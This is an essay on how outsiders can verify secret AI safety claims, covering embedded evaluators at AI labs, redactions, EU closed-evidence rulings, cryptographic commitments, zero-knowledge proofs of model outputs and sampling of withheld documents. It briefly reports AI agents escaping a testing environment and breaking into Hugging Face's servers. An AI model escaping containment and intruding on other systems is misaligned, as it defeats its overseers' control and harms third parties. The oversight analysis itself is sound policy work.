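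In exchange for access, METR agreed that Anthropic could redact its review or veto its publication. Anthropic did not use the veto, and METR rephrased only one minor point, which it said was not essential to its main conclusions. If Anthropic had used the veto, the public might never have seen METR's view of the redactions. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

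METR made some progress in its next project, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and to non-public information about how staff used and monitored them. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had no right to approve the report, but they could redact non-public information about themselves. A company could also leave the project without the public being told, at any time before it approved the release of its information, so a reader could not have known whether a fifth company had taken part and withdrawn.

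METR openly described how needing the companies' goodwill affected its work. It objected to relatively few redactions and noted them publicly only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. This is a reasonable editorial standard, but an evaluator with a legal right of access could have applied it without worrying about whether the companies would invite it back.

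METR got much more access in the autumn. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR spent more than eleven weeks inside Anthropic assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team's work amounted to roughly two and a half full-time jobs. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis.

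METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where evidence is missing, but they cannot check whether that evidence supports the conclusions.

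A cleared reviewer can also compare the public and secret versions of the same document. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its August report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was not false, but readers of that version alone could not have seen the problem.

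Counting redactions does not reveal everything withheld, because a company can leave a fact out of a report from the start. A reviewer therefore needs the records behind the report as well as its unredacted text. METR had no specific redactions to assess when it wrote its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on an earlier Anthropic report, but it still drew on private material.

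METR therefore has considerable access and skill, and is increasingly free to describe what it cannot publish. But it has no power to stop a model or make a company answer, and a company that dislikes a review can decline the next one.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Many outside evaluators used to test only the finished version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst dangers arise during training and internal deployment. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access".

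The programme that followed is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four organisations: Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

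Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about such models. This restriction is serious because outsiders cannot test these models themselves. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them. If a sole developer adopted the same arrangement, its board would learn about a dangerous internal model, but the public would not.

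Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms of the agreement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

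Critics think it is a mistake to restrict evaluators' conversations with staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantial discussion. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with staff help evaluators find their blind spots, and that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such programmes exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

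### Three dismissals and the fear of speaking

Employees will tell a reviewer little if they think they could lose their jobs for it. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact. In early October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

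OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct by all three but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

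Korbak gives a different account, saying that OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the unprecedented investigation, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them. They feared the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or greatly reduce outside auditors' access.

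Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the details OpenAI has withheld. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, one of the four organisations it chose in November. The terms of that programme are narrower than Altman's promise, but there is no evidence that the dismissals were the reason.

Korbak and colleagues also asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would be useful whoever was right. A sole developer could put in writing which facts staff may tell a cleared reviewer, forbid managers from punishing them for it, and let an outside body hear any dispute. A general duty to answer the reviewer's questions would be better than a list of approved employees, because a manager who wants to hide a problem is unlikely to list the employee who noticed it.

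### Judges and closed evidence

Courts have more power than auditors because they can annul decisions. In some security cases, the government relies on closed evidence, which it shows to the judge but not to the person it is accusing. Some countries appoint special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who argue on the person's behalf but generally may not discuss the secret material with them.

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, spent eleven years on a United Nations list of people supposedly linked to Osama bin Laden. States had to freeze the assets of everyone on the list. The EU copied the listing and gave Kadi only a summary of the reasons. In *Kadi II* (2013), the Court of Justice held that EU judges must check whether at least one of the reasons has a solid factual basis. An authority can ask the judges to withhold secret evidence from the listed person, and the judges may decide that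 a summary is enough. If the authority refuses to show the evidence to the judges too, they must decide without it. The Court found one of the reasons against Kadi too vague and the others unproven.

By then Kadi was already off the list. The UN Security Council had appointed an Ombudsperson, who hears requests to be removed from this list, gathers information from governments and recommends an outcome. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name takes effect after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee votes to keep the name or one member refers the case to the Security Council. Governments still do not have to show the Ombudsperson their secret evidence, but few reviewers in any international organisation have as much power. A sole developer could copy the rule by releasing any document its cleared reviewer recommended releasing, unless all nine founders objected. Under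 Euratom's rule, by contrast, a single state can keep a document secret.

In the same summer the Court decided the case of ZZ, a man with French and Algerian nationality whom Britain had refused to readmit on security grounds. According to Matevžič (2026), in *Bukla (C-26/25)*, the Court ruled that the authorities may limit a person's right to an effective remedy only as far as strictly necessary, and must always tell that person the essence of the grounds. The authorities can still conceal details such as an informant's name or how they intercepted a call.

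Matevžič works for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation that has spent seven years on cases in which Hungarian security agencies sent the immigration authority binding opinions without giving reasons. Neither the authority nor the foreigner concerned learned why he was supposedly dangerous. The government argued that the system was fair because judges could read the classified file.

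The Court of Justice rejected this argument in *GM*, a 2022 asylum case. It held that a judge's access to the file cannot replace the applicant's own access to the relevant information or make up for his inability to defend his interests. For example, a judge could read an informant's report carefully and still not know that the accused man was in hospital on the day he supposedly met a spy, and he could not tell her unless he knew that the date mattered.

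In *NW and PQ* (2024) the Court applied the same minimum to residence permits for certain family members of EU citizens. PQ had come to Hungary in 2005 as a professional footballer and was raising two Hungarian children there. Hungary's supreme court responded in 2025 with a new procedure, in which a public prosecutor reads the secret file and tells the judge whether the foreigner is a danger. The prosecutor may not tell the foreigner anything. Matevžič notes that the judge does not have to explain why she accepts or rejects the prosecutor's view.

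The prosecutor was in effect a cleared reviewer acting for the foreigner. PQ's case returned to the Court of Justice as *Bukla*, this time over an order to leave Hungary and a ten-year ban on returning. The Court's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-26/25* (2026), a press release from July, reports that the Court found the prosecutor's involvement was not enough to protect PQ's rights. PQ had to learn the essence of the grounds and be able to use it in his defence.

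However, the Court held that EU law does not require the national court to check whether officials classified the information lawfully, or to let PQ read it. The national court must still be able to draw conclusions from the authorities' refusal to disclose their grounds and evidence, and to judge the decision only on what they have disclosed to it.

### A changed opinion or a single sentence

After *GM*, Hungarian courts began to order new procedures in which the authorities had to disclose the essence of the grounds. Matevžič reports that in several cases the security agencies issued new opinions finding that the person was no longer a risk, and so avoided explaining their original assessment. When they maintained that someone was dangerous, they often disclosed very little, in some cases only one sentence naming an article of the criminal code that the person had allegedly broken.

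The agencies may have changed their opinions because the original findings were weak, or because they had good evidence but preferred to let someone stay in Hungary rather than risk exposing a source. Matevžič gives no figures, and her organisation represents the people affected. Still, the duty to explain changed what the agencies did, even though no outsider had obtained the secret files.

An AI developer whose charter required it to publish the essence of its reasons for using a dangerous model might likewise write a single sentence, saying that the model had passed all the required tests. The charter would therefore need to say what the explanation must cover at a minimum, such as what serious harm the model could help with, which safeguards the managers were relying on, and whether any reviewer had disagreed.

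### When the decision affects everybody

The right to the essence of the grounds protects a person against whom an authority has made a decision. If a sole developer refused a company a licence for a large training run, or withdrew a scientist's clearance, the company or the scientist could ask why. The journalist could not, because the developer's decision to keep using its model is not a decision against her. José Maria Sison had the opposite problem, because he was personally affected but the Court told him that the access regulation served only the general public.

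The reasoning in *GM* applies only partly to the public. An accused person knows a great deal about his own life, but most people have no special knowledge that would help judge an AI test. Some do, such as hospital engineers who may know that their hospital uses old software the testers never tried to break. They would need to know roughly what the model can do before they could warn anyone. A cleared reviewer could speak to such people without revealing the secret methods, if the developer let her disclose the essence of the danger.

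*Bukla*'s rule on refusals to disclose may transfer more easily. A reviewer could treat any evidence that the developer would not show her as if it did not exist. A safety case that depended on a secret experiment would then fail until she had read the results, so the developer would have to choose between keeping the experiment secret and using the model. She could not enforce this alone, because under Forethought's draft treaty a supermajority of member states decides when to deploy a model. The member states would have to agree in advance not to deploy one without her approval.

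Going to court would be difficult even if the developer were an EU body. People can normally challenge an EU act addressed to someone else only if it affects them directly and individually. Families from several countries, including Kenya and Fiji, sued over the EU's climate targets, and in 2021 the Court of Justice dismissed their case because they had not shown that the targets affected them individually. Someone who feared an AI model that threatened the whole world would have the same difficulty.

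### Immunity from suit

Outside the EU, the developer's immunity could stop a claimant even earlier. International organisations have immunity so that no single government can control them through its courts. This immunity often covers their archives, so if someone sued one of the sole developer's contractors, the court might be unable to obtain the developer's copy of the test report.

Immunity can protect an organisation that has done serious harm. UN peacekeepers almost certainly brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and nearly 10,000 people died. The UN refused the victims' claims for compensation in 2013. A treaty required the UN to provide some way of settling such disputes, but an American appeals court held in 2016 that the UN was immune whether or not it had done so.

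The European Court of Human Rights has held that judges deciding whether to uphold an international organisation's immunity should consider whether the claimants have another reasonable way to pursue their claim. In 2013, however, it accepted the UN's immunity from a case brought by relatives of people killed in the Srebrenica massacre, although they had no other way to sue the UN.

The founders of an AI developer could use the treaty to waive its immunity for certain claims, or create a tribunal with cleared judges and technical staff to hear them. If only people who had suffered damage could sue, the tribunal would usually act too late, so the founders could also let the cleared reviewer bring a case when the developer refused her a document or ignored her findings.

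## Proving claims without revealing the secret

An outsider can check some facts about secret material without receiving it or relying on a cleared reviewer's word. The journalist might want to know whether anyone has altered the report since a certain date, whether a particular statement in it about the model is true, or whether the developer has left anything out. Cryptography can show almost conclusively whether the report has been altered, and it can now prove some statements about what a model did, but it helps little in finding omissions.

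### Fixing a report today and opening it later

A cryptographic commitment is a published code that fixes a document's content without revealing it. The developer makes the code with a hash function, a standard calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to find two files that give the same string.

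Suppose the sole developer finishes a safety report in March 2030 and cannot publish it yet.

1. An employee adds a long random number to the end of the file and runs the file through the hash function.
2. The developer publishes the code with the date, and newspapers and foreign libraries keep copies of it.
3. The developer stores the file in a secure archive.
4. In 2035 the developer releases the file, including the random number. The journalist runs the same hash function on her own computer and compares the result with the code from 2030.

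If the codes match, she has the text exactly as it stood in March 2030. If a manager had since rewritten an awkward paragraph, the codes would differ. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, someone who suspected that a one-word report said either "passed" or "failed" could hash both words and see which gave the published code.

Anthropic has used commitments for dangerous findings about software. By April 2026, its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in other people's programs, and over 99% of these flaws were unrepaired. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore published codes for 15 reports and attack programs instead of the documents themselves. They promised to release each document when the repair process was complete, at most 135 days after telling the people who maintain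 the software. The accompanying announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), makes the same promise without the deadline.

As Carlini and colleagues point out, a commitment proves nothing about what is in a file, which could even be empty. If a developer commits to a false safety report, the commitment only makes later changes to the report detectable. It also can't force the developer to open the file, so the charter would have to set a date for opening it. But it does prove that a file existed, which applicants in the EU cases about missing messages had to establish from interviews and press reports.

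A single code for the whole report can't be used to check a redacted version, because removing a sentence changes the code. The developer can instead make a separate code for each paragraph and combine these into the one it publishes. If it then released forty paragraphs in 2031 and only the codes for the two it withheld, anyone could confirm that the forty came from the original report and that exactly two were missing. Large developers in California already have to keep the unredacted text, so publishing the combined code would take almost no extra work.

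### Marbles, warheads and metal cubes

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012) explain the idea with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice has two bags and wants to convince Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and pours a large random number of marbles into each pair, the same number in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that she did this. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both buckets to check that the totals match.

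If the totals are equal, Bob can be fairly confident that the bags matched. He cannot tell how many marbles they held, because he never learned how many were already in the last two buckets. If the bags had differed, Alice would have had to hide the difference in one pair of buckets and hope that Bob left that pair until last. She would succeed one time in ten, or one time in a thousand if Bob made her repeat the procedure three times.

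The marbles stand for neutrons. Past arms control treaties limited missiles and bombers, which inspectors can count without looking inside a warhead. If a treaty also required countries to dismantle warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that each object was a real warhead without learning its secret design.

The same three researchers published a fuller version, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), in *Nature*. The host country knows what image a genuine warhead makes when neutrons pass through it. Out of the inspector's sight, it preloads sets of detectors with the negative of that image. The inspector then randomly chooses which set to use on the warhead under test and which to use on a reference warhead she already accepts as genuine, perhaps because she picked it from a deployed missile herself. Neutrons passing through a matching warhead fill in the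 negative exactly, so every detector finishes with about the same count and the inspector sees a blank picture. If someone has removed or replaced a part, the picture is not blank, so a host that cheats also risks revealing something about its design. In slides for a talk at Los Alamos, Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

Early results came from computer simulations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) then built a working version, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, and tested it on two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel. When the hidden arrangement of cubes matched the reference, the seven detectors showed only random noise. The system clearly detected a left-to-right swap, an extra steel cube and a missing one. Detection was less certain when an aluminium cube replaced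 a steel one, because chance alone would produce that result about 1.3% of the time. The experiment used one viewing angle and one neutron energy, and tests with nuclear material were still to come.

Other physicists have since tried a different method, described in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019). The host puts a filter of unknown thickness in the beam, so the inspector can learn at most the combined material of the filter and the object. Yet *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (2023) reports that decades of research have not produced a fully formulated best procedure.

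All these methods prove that two objects match. Inspectors still need another way to establish that the reference warhead is genuine, and an AI developer's critics would have a similar problem establishing which model the developer actually uses.

### Proofs about an AI model's answers

For an AI model, the developer would first publish a commitment to the weights. The developer could then prove that the model with those weights gave a certain answer to a certain question, and a checker could verify the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the developer. The difficulty is the amount of computation required, because the proof has to cover the billions of calculations a large model does for every word.

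The computation needed for these proofs has fallen quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, a system from 2024, on a model with 7 billion parameters, or individual weights. In the November issue of *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reported proofs for models with about 32 billion parameters and compared them with FlashProve, a new Anthropic system that handles 400 billion. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) deals with training, where the developer would prove how it produced the model. The table gives lengths in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

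| System | Largest model in the reported tests | Time to make the proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters (others report 13 billion) | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, or about 6.4 cents | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 111 tokens a second, in batches | Yes |
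| zkLLMPoT (training) | 13 billion | 131 seconds for a 512-token challenge | Yes |

Sable and FlashProve each ran on a single chip. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them completely. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public, or auditors whom the developer allows to see the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI* also describes a much faster spot check, which a client can verify in about 12 milliseconds, but it discloses the weights along the path it checks.

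Suppose the hacking test had 200 tasks, and the model read or produced 100,000 tokens on each. At Sable's price, proving all 20 million tokens in separate pieces would cost about $310 and take one chip a little over five days. The real cost would be higher, because long transcripts need more computation per token and the developer's model would probably be larger. Even at a hundred times the price, the proof would cost about $31,000, a trivial sum for an organisation that trains such models.

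For tests of this size, money is therefore a less serious obstacle than the fact that these systems prove the behaviour of a slightly different model. AI chips normally round numbers in ways that vary from run to run, so Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of one model scored 81.8% on a broad test of knowledge, against 83.2% for the original, and its first choice of next token differed about 14% of the time. With FlashProve, the first choice differed 7% to 9% of the time. A developer could also run the whole-number version in practice, so that the proof applies to the model that staff really use.

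*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes checking random parts of the original computation instead. Song reports that proving the computation for a prompt with FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as processing the prompt in an ordinary deployment. With the standard settings, however, Song's method can accept a run in which nearly half of the computation is wrong, and stricter settings require several times more work. The fullest demonstration used a model with 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds.

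In a hacking test, the model also runs commands on a target computer and reads the replies, and Song's proof does not show that those replies are true. Both Song and Solberg prove how a model produced a response, so a claim such as "it succeeded in 12% of attempts" would require a further proof that the developer scored the responses correctly. No proof of this kind shows that the testers asked hard questions or gave the model good tools.

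Proofs of training are further from practical use. The zkLLMPoT figure covers a challenge of 512 tokens, while a leading model is trained on trillions. The time needed to commit to the weights also grows with the model, by 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. Nobody could yet use such a proof to show that a large model was trained only on the data its developer described.

### Running the test inside a sealed chip

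Secure hardware is a cheaper way to test a secret model. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that runs only approved programs and keeps their data from everyone, including the chip's owner. The developer would load its model's weights, and a reviewer would load her secret test questions. The chip would output only a score and a digital signature confirming which program and weights it had used. The reviewer would never see the weights, and the developer could not train its next model on her questions.

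In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend this for countries that want to evaluate each other's models. The environment could also show that the tested weights are the ones the developer deploys, which addresses the problem of ensuring that the reference is genuine. Nvidia already sells chips with the basic feature. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of such tests to be available soon, but warned that existing chips might not be secure enough against a determined state.

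A checker can verify a mathematical proof herself on an ordinary computer, whereas a signature from a chip is only as reliable as the company that made the chip and holds its master keys. This may be good enough for a company that wants to reassure its customers. A country outside the sole developer would have less reason to trust a signature from an American chip, especially if it suspected the United States of controlling the developer.

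Scher and Thiergart add that the science of testing is still young, so many important properties of a model might remain impossible to verify even on perfect hardware. For example, running a test inside a secure chip does not help if nobody knows how to measure whether a model would deceive its operators.

### Thirty documents out of a thousand

The journalist cannot use any of these methods to find out whether a second, worse report exists. Assurance that nothing worse has been withheld is the hardest kind to give, and the Acheson-Lilienthal Report demanded this kind of assurance for negotiators.

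A cleared reviewer can at least estimate how often the developer withholds documents without good reason. Suppose a register lists 1,000 withheld documents, and she draws 30 at random and reads them. If the register has N documents, of which the developer wrongly withheld K, and she reads n, her chance of finding at least one of the K is

P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n documents from N. The fraction is the chance that every document she draws is one the developer was right to withhold.

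If the developer wrongly withheld 10%, the first document she reads has a 900/1000 chance of being properly secret, the second 899/999, and so on down to 871/971 for the thirtieth. The product of these fractions is about 4%, so she has a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake. If the developer wrongly withheld only 1%, the fractions run from 990/1000 to 961/971 and their product is about 74%, so her chance falls to 26%. She would have to read about 260 documents to have a 95% chance of finding a mistake at that rate.

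Reading 30 documents is thus a good way to discover that an organisation habitually keeps too much secret, but she would draw a single alarming report only 3% of the time. She should therefore read everything about the most dangerous models and sample the rest. The developer should publish a commitment to the register before the draw, and the random numbers should come from a source it does not control, such as a public lottery. The developer then could not remove a document after learning that she had drawn it.

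A sample drawn from the register cannot include a document that was never entered in it. The reviewer could read all 1,000 registered documents and still know nothing about a 1,001st that was left out. She would need evidence from another source that it should exist.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking what a developer declares from checking that it has declared everything. To check that nothing was left out, inspectors would add up the chip time that the declared work needed and compare it with the time that the chips were running. For example, 10,000 chips running throughout a 30-day month provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared work accounts for 7 million, the remaining 200,000 are far too few to train a frontier model, so the inspectors could be confident that the developer had not secretly trained one on those chips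 that month.

But those hours would be more than enough for a secret round of hacking tests, and a meeting about the results uses no chips. Small experiments are also hard to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two well-known models with less computing power than eight leading chips provide. Chip accounting can therefore show that no large training run is missing from the register, but it reveals hardly anything about missing test reports or minutes, so the reviewer has to ask people who were there about those.

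### Which tools are ready

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts about how states could verify an agreement covering AI development that uses thousands of chips for months. They describe six approaches that could each provide separate evidence. The table adds a seventh, physical inspection, which Scher and Thiergart assess.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
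|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Where the declared chips are, and whether any leave | Could start at once if states let inspectors in |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything that staff know, including missing documents | Ready, but somebody has to come forward |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Other treaties use them; their effectiveness is unclear |
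| National intelligence | Hidden data centres and projects | States already do this, but outsiders can rarely check the findings |
| Security features inside AI chips | Which programs the chips ran | Unsolved technical problems, and some chips may need replacing |
| Devices that record the data passing between chips | Whether the chips did only the declared work | Needs research; the strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
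| Power meters, combined with repeating some of the work | Whether the declared work accounts for the chips' activity | Unsolved technical problems, and needs computers that all sides trust |

Most methods that rely on people are available, while most that rely on machines need years of work. Scher and Thiergart reached the same conclusion in 2024 and argued that states could often make up for missing technology by allowing more access. For example, an inspector who can walk through a data centre needs a special chip less. This approach would suit a sole developer, because its founders could write inspectors' right of entry into its treaty before it built anything.

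Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research and warns that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. Several could be adapted to test whether a register of documents is complete. For example, at least five employees from different departments could regularly sign a statement that they know of no test missing from the register. Permanent inspectors could also work on site, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

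Scher also suggests that an AI system could read a developer's code and research notes and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors would learn no trade secrets. It could compare the notes with the register and flag any test that appeared in one but not the other. Inspectors would first have to be sure that the system had seen everything and done the job well, and Scher presents both as open problems.

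All three surveys appeared before FlashProve. The largest model in a published proof of this kind had 13 billion parameters in 2024 and 400 billion in 2026, so proofs about a model's answers may be usable sooner than the chip-based methods in the table. This progress does not help with finding undeclared work.

### Convincing a government and convincing the public

Most of this research is about how one government could convince another that its claims are true. A rival government can send its own specialists, insist on using its own equipment and compare the results with what its spies report. It mainly wants to know how many chips the developer has and whether the developer is training something forbidden. The public may care more about whether managers ignored a warning, but chips and power meters do not record that.

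A check that convinces a rival government may not convince the public. The inspector in the warhead protocol trusts the blank picture because she knows she chose the detectors at random. Someone watching a film of the inspection cannot rule out that the two sides agreed on the choice beforehand. Baker and colleagues also envisage confidential checks, and whistleblowers who report to the verifiers rather than the press. Two governments could therefore verify each other's claims while their citizens learned nothing.

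Commitments and the newer proofs about AI models do not have this limitation. The developer publishes them once, and a university in Nairobi can check them as well as a ministry in Washington. Sable's checking program takes about 19 seconds to check a 4,096-token proof on one core of an ordinary processor. Most people could not follow the mathematics, but many independent specialists could, without needing a clearance or an invitation.

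The results of inspections and chip counts become public only if the rules require it. An AI treaty could require inspectors to report publicly after every visit which claims they tried to verify, which they confirmed, and which they could not check because the developer refused them access.

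## When outsiders have reason to trust a body they cannot inspect

Inspections, proofs and samples would all leave some things unchecked, and people outside the sole developer would have to decide what to believe about those things. The philosopher Onora O'Neill considers this normal. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), excerpts from her BBC lectures, she argues that people need trust because every guarantee is incomplete. For example, auditors check a company's accounts, but then somebody has to trust the auditors.

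### Trust and trustworthiness

People give trust, while trustworthiness is a quality of the person or organisation they give it to. Investors trusted Bernard Madoff with billions of dollars while he was defrauding them, and some parents mistrusted a measles vaccine that was much safer than the disease. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill argues that the aim should therefore be for people to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust others, rather than to raise trust in general.

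Opinion polls do not help much in judging whether a particular body deserves trust. O'Neill cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists, but a patient cannot learn from either figure whether her own doctor is any good. Richard Wilson, a former head of the British civil service, thought it at least arguable in *Trust in Public Life* (2009) that the public trusts too easily.

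People's behaviour is sometimes better evidence of trust than what they tell pollsters. O'Neill takes drinking tap water as a sign of trust, because anyone who seriously mistrusts it can boil it or buy bottled water. But nobody can opt out of a public harm, and she thinks people's behaviour reveals very little when they have no choice. If a billion people used the sole developer's models, it might only mean they could not get anything better.

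To place trust well, an outsider needs evidence about how honest, competent and reliable someone is in a particular matter, and what their motives are. She might trust a developer's engineers to guard the model weights but not its managers to report their own mistakes. This evidence is hard to get because, as O'Neill points out, untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. Audits and similar checks can supply indirect evidence, if non-experts can use it.

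O'Neill thinks many of these checks do more harm than good. If officials rank schools by exam results, a school has a reason to choose an easier exam. A developer that had to report how many safety tests its model passed would have a similar reason to choose easy tests. O'Neill also observes that trust, as reported in polls, fell over the decades in which accountability grew. This argument is weak, and less persuasive than her examples of bad incentives, because she herself considers such polls poor evidence.

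The lecture *Trust and Transparency* argues that openness destroys secrecy but does not necessarily reduce deception, and can give people new ways to deceive. A developer could hide one alarming page among ten thousand published ones. But secrecy also makes lying safer, because nobody can check the lie against the records.

### Judging decisions and judging procedures

To judge whether the managers were right to keep using a dangerous model, an outsider would need the test log, a description of the safeguards and some idea of what would have happened if they had stopped. She could more easily find out whether they followed a sound procedure, such as getting an independent test, recording objections and waiting for the results before deciding.

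A sound procedure can still produce a bad decision, and reckless managers may be lucky. If their methods carry a 5% chance of disaster with each new model, they would still have a perfect record after ten models about 60% of the time. When the feared event is rare and catastrophic, a good record is weak evidence, and the procedure deserves more attention.

A body's managers can follow a procedure without taking it seriously. They might invite objections the evening before a deadline or hire the tester most likely to agree with them. An outsider who learned only that they had completed every step could not tell whether they had taken the procedure seriously. She would also need to know what objections people raised and how the managers answered them.

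### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Under Forethought's draft treaty, the sole developer would both build models and license large training runs, so outsiders would have to decide whether to obey it as well as whether to believe it. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, sets out a standard for such bodies. They call an institution legitimate if it has the right to rule, whatever people think of it. People then have a reason to comply with its rules, or at least not to obstruct them, even if they dislike a particular rule.

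The consent of states is not enough to give an institution this right, because many governments are dictatorships with no legitimacy to pass on. Buchanan and Keohane normally require the continuing consent of democracies, but do not think this is enough either. A weak democracy may have no realistic choice but to join, and voters tend to disregard the interests of foreigners. Global democracy would need a worldwide political community that does not exist.

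They add three requirements. An institution must not persist in violating basic human rights. It must provide benefits that no feasible alternative could provide significantly better. Its conduct must roughly match its stated procedures and goals. An institution can meet these requirements to varying degrees, and one that falls short may still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets these requirements, so Buchanan and Keohane use openness as a substitute test. It may be easier to see that an institution refuses to answer questions about its rules than to discover that it is breaking them. They say an institution that persistently withholds the information people need to judge it should be presumed illegitimate for that reason alone. They compare the public to someone buying a used car from a seller who will not let a mechanic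 look at it.

Outsiders must also be able to contest the institution's claims. It has to give public reasons for its most important policies and let critics respond in time. Critics must be able to challenge its goals and even whom it answers to. The World Bank, for example, was highly accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors. The sole developer could have the same fault. Its nine founders are all democracies, so it might easily meet the requirement of democratic consent while answering to nobody in Kenya or Brazil.

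Buchanan and Keohane think that scattered critics can restrain officials who know far more than the critics do. One group may have a copy of a budget, another a former employee's account and a third some technical expertise. Officials cannot predict when somebody will combine these, so they have a reason to behave well. This works less well if only one organisation has the most advanced models, because few outsiders would have the skills or equipment to interpret the information.

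The comparison with a used car is also imperfect, because an honest seller has little reason to refuse a mechanic's inspection, while a careful AI developer has good reason not to publish instructions for breaking into a bank. A refusal is evidence of bad conduct only if a well-run body would be less likely to refuse than a badly run one.

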